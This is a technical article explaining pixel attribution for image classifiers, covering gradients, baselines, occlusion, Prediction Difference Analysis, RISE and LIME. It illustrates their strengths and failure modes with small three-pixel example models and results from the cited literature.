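# Perturbation-based and axiomatic attribution for image classifiers: occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and their limits

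## What a pixel attribution map is and what it compares

Pixel attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of an image classifier, a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. These techniques give each pixel or region a number, called an attribution, for its part in one of those scores. An attribution map, which many papers call a heat map or a saliency map, lays out the attributions in the shape of the picture and colours them by size. Perturbation methods calculate attributions by changing the picture and recording what happens to the score. Axiomatic methods start from properties that a good attribution ought to have and derive a formula from them. The main example is integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The paper suggests a medical use, in which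 a network that predicts a condition from a scan could show the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction.

### From pixels to scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_N)$ and returns one number per class. The list has one brightness value per pixel, or three values per pixel for a colour picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented some of the first pixel attribution maps, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

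The last layer of such a network produces raw scores, or logits, $z_1, \ldots, z_C$, which can be of any size and either sign. A function named softmax then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

People read these as probabilities. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27.

A map can be computed for either a logit or a probability, and the choice can change the map. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12 and 11 give the same probabilities as 2 and 1 (0.73 and 0.27). *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) explains how this can make the two maps differ. Suppose a network adds ten times the brightness of some corner pixel to every logit. Brightening that pixel raises every logit but leaves the probabilities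 unchanged, so a map of a logit marks the pixel as important. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect by adding to all of a classifier's logits an amount that depended on one corner of a late layer. The heat maps computed from logits were strongly distorted, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

Probabilities also have drawbacks, although Lerma and Lucas favour them in general. Softmax flattens close to certainty. The slope of a probability with respect to its own logit is $y_c(1 - y_c)$, which is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, so a map built from slopes can fade where the classifier is most confident. A probability can also rise only because the logit of another class has fallen. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for preferring logits when they generated pictures typical of a class, and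 they also used logits for their maps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a formula for the effect in Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. The map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the logit map of the chosen class and the logit map of each other class. A probability map therefore reflects the evidence for the chosen class relative to the others, rather than the evidence for that class alone, as a logit map does.

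Researchers have not settled on whether to use logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for integrated gradients, but *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of that type did better on logits. It also noted that attribution methods often leave unclear which of the two they use, so it is worth checking this before comparing two maps.

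### Slopes and colours

The gradient of an output is the list of its slopes, one for each pixel. The slope for pixel $i$, written $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output $S_c$ for class $c$ changes when pixel $i$ brightens by a tiny amount and every other pixel stays fixed. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes, so the gradient takes very little computation.

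The case for using slopes as attributions starts from a linear model, $S_c = w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_Nx_N + b$, where the slopes are the weights $w_i$ and the size of a weight is a sensible measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one picture it behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the slopes at that picture. Simonyan and colleagues built their maps on this approximation. They took the absolute value of each slope and, for colour pictures, the largest of the three values at each pixel.

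Taking absolute values discards the sign. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves this kind of map out of its comparison for that reason. It describes a convention that colours a pixel red if it raises the output and blue if it lowers it. Depending on the paper, a strong colour can therefore mean either that the pixel supports the label or only that it matters, in one direction or the other. Gradient maps also tend to look noisy, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes, and many later methods began as attempts to clean them up.

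### Two three-pixel models

Real classifiers are too large to check an attribution by hand, so it helps to have models small enough that the right answer is plain. Take pictures of three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and two models:

- Model A: $\min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$
- Model B: $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$

Neither formula contains $x_3$, so both models ignore the third pixel. Model A needs either of the other two pixels, and Model B needs both:

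| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The picture to explain is all ones, $(1, 1, 1)$. The baseline, a reference picture that stands for the absence of everything, is all zeros. Both models output 1 on the picture and 0 on the baseline.

The plain gradient at the picture differs between the two models. In Model A, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, above the cap of 1. Dimming $x_1$ by 0.01 lowers the sum to 1.99, but the output stays at 1. All three slopes are zero, so the map is **0, 0, 0**. In Model B, dimming either $x_1$ or $x_2$ by 0.01 lowers the output from 1 to 0.99, so the map is **1, 1, 0**.

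The zeros for Model A are correct slopes but misleading attributions, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0, yet the map gives them the same score as a pixel that the model ignores. This problem is usually called saturation. The evidence has already pushed the output to its maximum, so a little more or less of it changes nothing. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a small network that behaves just like Model A, and shows that setting either input to zero on its own also leaves the output unchanged, so the problem is not limited to gradients.

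The gradient can understate a pixel's effect even where the output is not perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the one-pixel function $1 - e^{-5x}$ as an example. Brightening the pixel from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the slope at 1 is about 0.034.

The gradient does better on Model B because it separates the pixels that matter from the one that does not. But its two values of 1 add up to 2, while the output rose by only 1 between the baseline and the picture. So although these values correctly describe the effect of small changes, they cannot serve as shares of the credit.

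### What the picture is compared with

A gradient compares a picture with almost identical pictures. Showing what $x_1$ and $x_2$ do in Model A requires a comparison with a more distant picture, one from which something is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to the way people assign blame, which involves considering how things would have gone without the cause. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects the same idea to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" and to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines that an event had not happened and asks whether the outcome would still have occurred.

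Deleting a pixel is harder than deleting an event because the network needs a number in every position, so the method must replace whatever it removes. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition because they consider the network's prediction on it neutral. Shrikumar and colleagues base the choice on knowledge of the problem, guided by the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They consider plain gradients limited because these use no reference and so describe the output only at the one image.

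Correctly computed attributions can differ because they represent absent pixels differently. In Model B, $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles when the baseline is all zeros, so a method that treats them alike and distributes the whole rise in output must give each of them one half. If the baseline is $(1, 0, 0)$ instead, the output still rises from 0 to 1, but all the credit goes to $x_2$, because the first pixel is the same in the baseline and the picture and the model ignores the third. Sarpong and Commey work through the same contrast with the function $x_1x_2$ and accept both results as valid, each for its own comparison. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." A reader therefore needs to know a map's baseline, or its way of removing pixels, to interpret it.

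### Three choices that define a removal-based method

Covert and colleagues went through 26 existing explanation methods and found that each one measures what happens when features go missing. ("Feature" is the general word for an input; in pictures it means a pixel or a region.) Three choices are enough to specify any of them:

1. how the method removes features, for instance by setting them to zero, blurring them or filling them in with a generative model;
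2. which output it studies, for instance the score of one class or the size of the model's error;
3. how it summarises the effects as one number per feature, or as a short list of important features.

Once the way of removing features and the output to study are fixed, every subset $S$ of the features has a value $u(S)$, which is the output when only the features in $S$ remain. Three pixels have 8 subsets, and 20 regions have more than a million. Nobody can look at that many values, so an attribution method has to condense them, and methods can do this in very different ways.

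Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented as a sensitivity analysis of the classifier's output, uses the simplest summary. It removes one feature, leaves the rest in place and records the drop:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

where $D$ is the full set of features. Covert and colleagues list its filler as zeros, though the original experiment slid a grey patch over the picture. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because many networks take in pictures from which the average training picture has already been subtracted, and for those a zero is a dull average colour rather than black.

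RISE, a method based on random masks, shares occlusion's filler and studies the same output. It differs in the summary. It hides a random half or so of the picture, records the score, repeats this many times and then gives each feature the average score over the trials in which that feature stayed visible:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(S) \mid i \in S\,]$$

Occlusion tests a region while the rest of the image is visible, whereas RISE tests it while different parts of the rest are hidden each time. Methods that summarize their tests differently can disagree even when they share a model, a filler and an output. Covert and colleagues tried 30 combinations of choices on a model that predicts income from census data. Of the five summaries they compared, the one RISE uses gave results far from all the others, though this experiment used tabular data rather than images.

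Integrated gradients moves all pixels together, evenly, from the baseline to the original image and averages the output's gradient with respect to each pixel along the way. It falls outside the scheme because it never removes some pixels while leaving the rest intact. Covert and colleagues therefore group it with the gradient methods, which rely on infinitely small changes. The user still chooses a baseline and an output, but the path from baseline to image replaces the summary over subsets.

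The two approaches are closely related. Ancona and colleagues show that the drop in the model's output when a single pixel is set to zero equals the pixel's value times the output's average slope as that pixel alone brightens from zero. With a black baseline, integrated gradients also multiplies the pixel's value by an average slope, but takes the average as every pixel brightens at once.

### Three questions people bring to a map

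Someone looking at a heat map may want to know what the model used, where the object is, or what would change the output. These questions have different answers, and a lot of confusion about attribution comes from treating them as one question.

These questions have different answers for Model A. The model used $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not $x_3$. Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone does not change the output, but removing both reduces it to zero. The formula does not show where the object is. If all three pixels show parts of a dog, a correct outline of the dog includes $x_3$, even though the model does not use it.

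Simonyan and colleagues combined two of the questions from the start. They wrote that their map marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and that these pixels can be expected to lie on the object. They then entered a system built on the maps in the 2013 ImageNet object localization contest, where its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This was a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without object positions, and it suggests that in ordinary photographs the pixels that affect the score often overlap with the object. The team also had to use colour to extend the highlighted area, because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

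A map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and agreement with an expert's outline is weak evidence of that. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf in which integrated gradients highlighted pixels of both. If the network does rely on the leaf, the map is faithful, though it is a poor guide to where the butterfly is. Sarpong and Commey warn that a map can also match a human's outline perfectly and still misdescribe a model that relies on something outside that outline.

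The difference between what the model used and what would change the output is easier to miss. Ancona and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums placed in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the forecast if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put 1,000 dollars in the first and 10 in the second, the first accounts for 1,050 dollars of the forecast and the second for only 100. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the contributions measured against a baseline a global one. (Covert and colleagues instead use "global" for explanations that cover a whole dataset.) *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the distinction and advises against ranking local methods against global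 ones. As a local attribution, the plain gradient is right about Model A, since no small change to the picture would change the output. It is wrong only if someone reads the three zeros as a list of what the model used.

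## Covering one region at a time with occlusion

Occlusion slides a plain patch over a picture and records how far the class score falls at each position. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus presented the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether a classifier recognises an object from the object itself or its surroundings. Occlusion needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on commercial systems whose weights are secret. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an advantage of perturbation methods for software that reads microscope slides.

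### The procedure and its cost

1. Run the classifier on the intact picture and note the score for the class of interest.
2. Place a square patch of one colour over the top left corner and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new score from the original one.
4. Move the patch by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole picture.

The difference in step 3 is the earlier $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$, with the area under the patch as feature $i$. A positive difference means the patch hid evidence for the class, while a negative one means the score rose because the patch hid evidence against it.

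The simplest map puts each drop at the centre of its patch. Another common version gives each pixel the average drop over all the patches that covered it. With a 64 by 64 patch and a stride of 8, a pixel in the middle of the picture lies under 64 patches and a corner pixel under only one, so values near the edges are averaged over far fewer patches.

On a 224 by 224 picture, those settings give $(224 - 64)/8 + 1 = 21$ positions in each direction. That makes $21 \times 21 = 441$ forward passes (runs of the network), plus one for the intact picture. A stride of 4 takes 1,681 passes and a stride of 1 takes 25,921.

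Zeiler and Fergus illustrated the method with three photographs. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball stayed visible. In a picture of a car, the output depended most on a wheel, although the strongest feature in a late layer of the network responded to the lettering on the car. In the third picture, the strongest feature responded to human faces, but the probability of the correct label fell when the dog was covered. These examples show that a strong response inside a network is a poor guide to what its output depends on, but three examples are too few to establish how often a network relies on the object rather than the background.

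### Patch size and stride

A patch that is too small can miss evidence spread over an area, and one that is too large blurs the map. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) demonstrated both errors with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because hiding so little of the ball barely changed the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball.

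The highlighted area grows because a larger patch can hide the ball from more positions. Suppose the score falls only when the patch covers the whole 19-pixel ball. Moving one pixel at a time, a 29-pixel patch can do that from 11 positions along each axis, and a 53-pixel patch from 35. If the map records each drop in score at the patch's centre, the larger patch produces a square 35 pixels wide. If touching the ball is enough to lower the score, the square is 71 pixels wide.

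The same team then measured the effect on 1,735 ordinary photographs. Changing the patch from 29 pixels to 5, 17, 41 or 53 altered the maps more than changing the settings of the other methods in that comparison. Changing it from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps almost identical, but their scores for locating the object still varied by about 10% of the average score. A small difference in localisation between two methods may therefore come from the patch size alone.

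Published advice on patch size rests mostly on how the maps look. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared six sizes between 10 and 90 pixels on a picture of a cat and favoured 35. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) chose 10 for a refinement of occlusion. Both choices were meant to balance sharpness and smoothness, but a map that looks good is not necessarily faithful. Since nobody knows in advance how large the relevant evidence is, it makes sense to compute maps at several sizes and distrust any detail that appears at only one.

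Some signals have a natural length for the occlusion window, though objects in photographs do not. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) applied occlusion to recordings of mains voltage with a window exactly one cycle long, because a shorter one would mix the evidence with effects of the wave's phase.

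The stride sets how finely the map can locate an effect. If the stride equals the patch width, no single patch fully covers a small feature on the border between two positions, so the map can understate that feature's effect. Overlapping patches reduce this problem. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applied occlusion to brain recordings and moved a 50-sample window by 25 samples at a time, partly to avoid abrupt jumps between neighbouring values.

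### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

The choice between logits and probabilities matters for occlusion as it does for gradients. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two on a picture of an elephant, where the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three logit maps looked alike because the same features support every kind. The probability maps differed and highlighted the ears as the feature that decided between the classes.

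Probabilities flatten near certainty, however, so a fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 is a drop of only 0.0009. Zintgraf and colleagues instead compare log-odds, $\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$, which fall from 13.3 to 10.0 in this example. Log-odds still compare the class with the others but do not flatten near 1. They cannot reveal evidence whose removal leaves the output unchanged.

### Evidence that the picture contains twice

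Occlusion misses the first two pixels in the three-pixel Model A, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, because either one alone keeps the output at 1. With zero as the filler and a patch of one pixel, the map of $(1, 1, 1)$ is **0, 0, 0**. For Model B, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the map is **1, 1, 0**, because covering either of the first two pixels reduces the output to 0. The plain gradient gave the same two maps, and the values for Model B again add up to twice the change in output.

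A two-pixel patch, moved one pixel at a time, changes the results. It covers first $x_1$ and $x_2$, then $x_2$ and $x_3$, and each pixel receives the average drop over the patches that covered it:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, one-pixel patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, two-pixel patch | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B, one-pixel patch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B, two-pixel patch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

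The larger patch reveals the evidence in Model A, but it gives two interchangeable pixels different scores because one is at the edge. In Model B, it gives the maximum score to a pixel that has no effect on the model's output. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves more generally that patch occlusion can credit a pixel with joint effects that don't involve it.

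Real classifiers often behave like Model A. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed a head or part of a body from a photograph of two zebras. Across five well-known networks, the probability of "zebra" never fell by more than 0.01, and sometimes rose slightly. Using logits instead of probabilities did not always help, so the effect cannot be fully explained by softmax changing little when the classifier is nearly certain.

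*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found the same redundancy across many photographs. It searched each image for minimal sets of patches, each enough on its own for a confident classification. Images had about two such sets on average when the sets could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch. If two separate sets are each sufficient, covering one leaves the other to support the label. A blank area in an occlusion map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier does not use that part of the image.

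Ancona and colleagues compared single-pixel occlusion with integrated gradients on an image of a handwritten zero, removing pixels in the order each method ranked them. The output changed faster with occlusion's order for about the first 20 pixels, then faster with the order from integrated gradients. In all their experiments, the sum of the occlusion scores predicted the effect of removing a group of pixels less accurately as the group grew.

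This happens because occlusion measures a region's effect only while everything else is present. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's added contribution over all the orders in which the features could be switched on. In Model A, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes before $x_2$ and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is one half. In Model B, $x_1$ adds 1 only if it comes after $x_2$, so its Shapley value is also one half. Occlusion considers only the orders in which $x_1$ comes last, so it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 in Model A and 1 in Model B.

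Sarpong and Commey accordingly describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition, meaning one set of features that are present. They say the estimate is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside, but statistical independence is not enough. Even if the brightnesses of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were entirely unrelated across a dataset, occlusion would still give 0, 0, 0 for Model A. Occlusion and Shapley values agree if the model simply adds the effect of the patch to the effect of everything outside it.

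### Covering regions in pairs

One remedy is to cover two regions at once. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) proposes measuring the effect of each feature and of each pair, then subtracting the single effects from the pair's effect to isolate the interaction. With occlusion, the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in Model A is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$, because the two pixels duplicate each other. In Model B it is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, which cancels the double counting. In both models, the single effects and the interaction add up to the true change of 1.

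The number of tests grows quickly. The 441 patch positions from the earlier example form 97,020 pairs. Dividing the picture into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels reduces this to 1,176 pairs but makes the map much coarser. Covering pairs also fails when the evidence occurs three times. If the output were $\min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, covering any two pixels would still leave it at 1. Finding the effect would require covering triples, and 49 squares form 18,424 of them.

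A greedy search avoids testing every combination. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) presents one such method, MoXI, whose computation grows with the square of the number of regions rather than exponentially. In the version that *H-Sets* (2026) used for comparison, the search starts with nothing visible and repeatedly reveals whichever region gives the highest score. For Model A, it finds a sufficient pixel in the first step. For Model B, all three pixels tie at zero in the first step because no pixel raises the score on its own.

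Gu and Tresp also show the classifier one patch at a time, enlarged to full size. They subtract the score of the patch alone from the score of the whole picture and divide the difference equally among all the other patches. For Model A, with zeros for the missing pixels, this gives the sensible answer 0.5, 0.5, 0. But for Model B it gives 1, 1, 1, which wrongly credits the ignored pixel. The method also relies on the classifier recognising things at any size and position, and Gu and Tresp advise against it for networks trained on centred digits.

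### Prediction Difference Analysis

A grey or black patch hides information, but its appearance can also change the score. Prediction Difference Analysis replaces the plain patch with several plausible fillings and averages the classifier's outputs. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko devised it in 2008 for classifiers in general, removing one feature at a time. Zintgraf and colleagues adapted it to images by removing whole patches and using the surrounding pixels to determine which fillings are plausible.

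For each patch $w$, their algorithm looks at a slightly larger square around it. A multivariate normal distribution, which describes how neighbouring pixel values vary together, supplies $K$ possible contents for the patch given its border. The algorithm classifies the picture with each filling and averages the probabilities:

$$\bar p_w = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\,(c \mid x \text{ with filling } k \text{ in } w)$$

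The patch's score is the log-odds of the class on the original picture minus the log-odds of $\bar p_w$. A pixel's score is the average score of all the patches that contain it. Zintgraf and colleagues placed a 10 by 10 patch at every position and used 10 fillings for each, which takes 462,250 forward passes on a 224 by 224 picture. On 2017 GPUs, one map took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

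They compared these fillings with patches copied from the same place in other pictures. The fillings based on the surroundings gave maps that concentrated more on the object and stopped highlighting pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. They also changed the meaning of the map, because a patch now scores highly only if it both matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Suppose the surroundings in Model B make $x_1 = 1$ with probability 0.9 and $x_1 = 0$ otherwise. The average output after removing $x_1$ is 0.9, so the probability drops by only 0.1, even though the model depends completely on $x_1$. A low score can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the patch or that the filling restored the evidence.

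Averaging also does not solve the problem with duplicated evidence. In Model A, the output stays at 1 for every value of $x_1$ as long as $x_2$ is visible, so the scores remain 0, 0, 0. Gu and Tresp make the same criticism. They suggest that the method sometimes marked the grass behind a tiger because removing part of the animal hardly changed the score, which made a slight drop from removing the background stand out.

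### Maps from several versions of a network

An occlusion map can depend on which particular network training happened to produce. In recent work, Chen and colleagues took a trained classifier of voltage disturbances and sampled other sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well. Three of the resulting networks correctly classified a signal as containing both a flicker and a sag (a temporary dip in voltage), but their occlusion maps differed on which disturbance drove the decision. The team therefore computes a map for every sampled network and reports the range of values at each point. This can keep a user from mistaking a quirk of one network for a property of the signal, though it does not make any single map more faithful to its own network. The computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, so with the image settings above, 50 sampled networks would need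 more than 22,000 forward passes for one picture.

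## Changing many regions at once with RISE, LIME and learned masks

Occlusion misses duplicated evidence because it hides one region while everything else stays visible. RISE, LIME and learned masks change many regions at once, so some of their tests remove both copies. RISE and LIME choose the regions at random, then RISE averages the results and LIME fits a formula to them. Learned-mask methods search for a small change to the image that has a large effect on the classifier's output.

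### How RISE turns random masks into a map

RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) scores a pixel by the average class score over the random masks that leave it visible. The class score of a masked picture is $f(x \odot m)$, where $x \odot m$ multiplies each pixel of the picture $x$ by its value in the mask $m$, which is 1 to keep the pixel and 0 to remove it. For a random mask $M$, the importance of pixel $i$ is $S_i = \mathbb{E}[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1]$.

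This expectation is a sum over all masks, each weighted by its probability given that pixel $i$ is visible. That probability is zero for a mask that hides the pixel, and $P(M = m)/P(M_i = 1)$ for a mask that shows it. Multiplying by $m_i$, which is 0 or 1, covers both cases:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{P(M_i = 1)} \sum_m f(x \odot m)\; m_i\; P(M = m)$$

There are far too many masks to list, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and averages. If each pixel is visible with probability $p$, the estimate is

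$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\; M_{k,i}$$

RISE uses the same $N$ runs of the classifier for every pixel. It multiplies each mask by the classifier's score for the masked image, adds the weighted masks together and divides by $pN$. Regions that tend to be visible when the score is high appear bright in the final map.

Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a photograph of several sheep that a classifier had partly labelled "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep.

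### Why the masks start as a 7 by 7 grid

For a 224 by 224 picture, the original settings build each mask in three steps:

1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with zeros and ones, each with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 with bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells. Each cell becomes about 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 piece, starting at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

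Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not switching the 50,176 pixels on and off independently, which would be simpler. First, slight changes to individual pixels can swing a classifier's score for reasons unrelated to what the picture shows. Second, there would be $2^{50176}$ possible masks, compared with $2^{49}$ for the grid, and a larger space takes more samples to cover. The interpolation avoids sharp edges in the masked pictures and makes the final map smooth. It also dims many pixels rather than fully keeping or removing them. The random shift varies where the cell borders fall.

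RISE uses 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers chosen by experiment. That is about 9 and 18 times as many runs as the occlusion example needs for its 441 patch positions.

Later users have changed these settings considerably. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 6,000 masks on a 6 by 6 grid and kept each cell with a probability of 0.1. At that rate, about 2% of the grids ($0.9^{36}$) have no visible cells, so those runs provide no information about where the evidence is.

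### Sampling noise

Two RISE maps of the same picture differ because they use different random masks. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many runs. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied RISE to weather forecasting models and compared maps made from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and only 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered just nine cases and used forecasting models rather than photo classifiers, but it suggests that a few hundred masks may be too few.

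Petsiuk and colleagues show some pictures in which their method, RISE, found the important features but left noise all over the background. They attribute this noise partly to the limited number of masks. They also report noisy maps for objects of varying sizes.

A finer grid can give a sharper map, but it needs many more masks. Suppose the classifier needs the whole of a feature that fills four cells of the 7 by 7 grid. All four are visible in one mask out of 16, or about 250 of 4,000. On a 14 by 14 grid the same feature fills 16 cells, which are all visible in one mask out of 65,536, so most runs of 4,000 masks would never show it whole. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) found a similar trade-off in practice. Maps from grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side settled quickly but were coarse, while those from grids with more than 12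 stayed noisy unless there were over 10,000 masks. Replacing the squares with irregular polygons helped modestly.

Some of the noise comes from the random choice of masks rather than from the classifier. If the score is the same number $c$ under every mask, the estimate for pixel $i$ is $c$ times the share of masks that showed it, divided by $p$, so the map is proportional to the average mask. With 4,000 on-off masks and $p = 1/2$, these random differences have a standard deviation of about 1.6% of $c$, which is enough to produce a convincing pattern when the colour scale is stretched to fit them. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) found cases of this, for instance where the object almost filled the frame, and counts a map as degraded if its correlation with the average mask is above 0.8. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that showed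 it, instead of by $pN$, removes this part of the noise.

### The ignored pixel that scores 3/4

Even with unlimited masks, RISE can give a high score to a pixel the model ignores. Model A, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, ignores $x_3$. We can score its pixels on the picture $(1, 1, 1)$, using masks that keep each pixel independently with probability one half. When $x_1$ is visible, the output is always 1, so $x_1$ scores 1, and so does $x_2$. When $x_3$ is visible, the output is 1 unless the mask hides both other pixels, which happens a quarter of the time, so $x_3$ scores 3/4.

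The remedy is to subtract the average output when the mask hides the pixel. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, proposed this correction for RISE:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, average when visible (RISE) | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Model A, average when hidden | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| **Model A, difference** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **0** |
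| Model B, average when visible (RISE) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Model B, average when hidden | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Model B, difference** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **0** |

If each region is kept with probability one half, the difference between the average score with a region kept and the average with it hidden is the region's Banzhaf value, a quantity from the study of voting power. Covert and colleagues point out this connection and note that RISE computes only the first average.

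For $p = 1/2$, each uncorrected RISE score equals the average output over all masks plus half the pixel's Banzhaf value. In the table's Model A, the average output is 3/4, so the scores are $3/4 + 1/4$, $3/4 + 1/4$ and $3/4 + 0$. The average is the same for every pixel and depends on how high the classifier's output stays on masked pictures in general. Only differences within a RISE map are meaningful, because a score of 3/4 can belong to an irrelevant pixel in one picture and a decisive one in another.

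In the real pictures that Hatakeyama and colleagues show, RISE scores ran from 0.016 to 0.023 in one map and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another, so no fixed threshold could separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. Their correction replaces the factor $M_{k,i}/p$ in the sum with $(M_{k,i} - p)/(p(1-p))$ and needs no extra runs. Positive values then mark pixels that raise the score on average, and negative values mark pixels that lower it.

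A pixel the classifier ignores provably gets a score of exactly zero when the masks switch each pixel on or off independently. When the masks are made by enlarging a coarse grid, an ignored pixel close to an important one is usually visible in the same masks, so it picks up some of its neighbour's score.

The same team also masked regions with several colours instead of only black. On a stop sign, the resulting maps showed that the red around the edge mattered far more than the other colours tested, which a map of positions alone cannot show.

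### LIME fits a formula to the same kind of test

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates the classifier near one input with a formula simple enough to read. For pictures it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw random subsets of the superpixels to keep, and grey out the rest (the choice of filler can change the result).
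3. Run the classifier on each altered picture.
4. Give each result a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original picture, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are present.

With $z_j = 1$ if superpixel $j$ is present and 0 if it is grey, the formula is

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j$$

and the coefficients $\phi_j$ are the attributions. To keep the answer short, LIME first selects a limited number of superpixels, 10 in the published picture examples, and fits coefficients only for those.

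The weights in step 4 largely determine what LIME measures. Covert and colleagues prove that if every subset has the same weight and the fit uses all superpixels with no penalty, the coefficients are Banzhaf values. For Model A, the fit is $\frac14 + \frac12 z_1 + \frac12 z_2$. If only the intact picture and the pictures with one region missing have nonzero weight, the coefficients are the occlusion scores, which are all 0 for Model A. Weights concentrated near the intact picture can therefore bring back the problem that random subsets were meant to solve.

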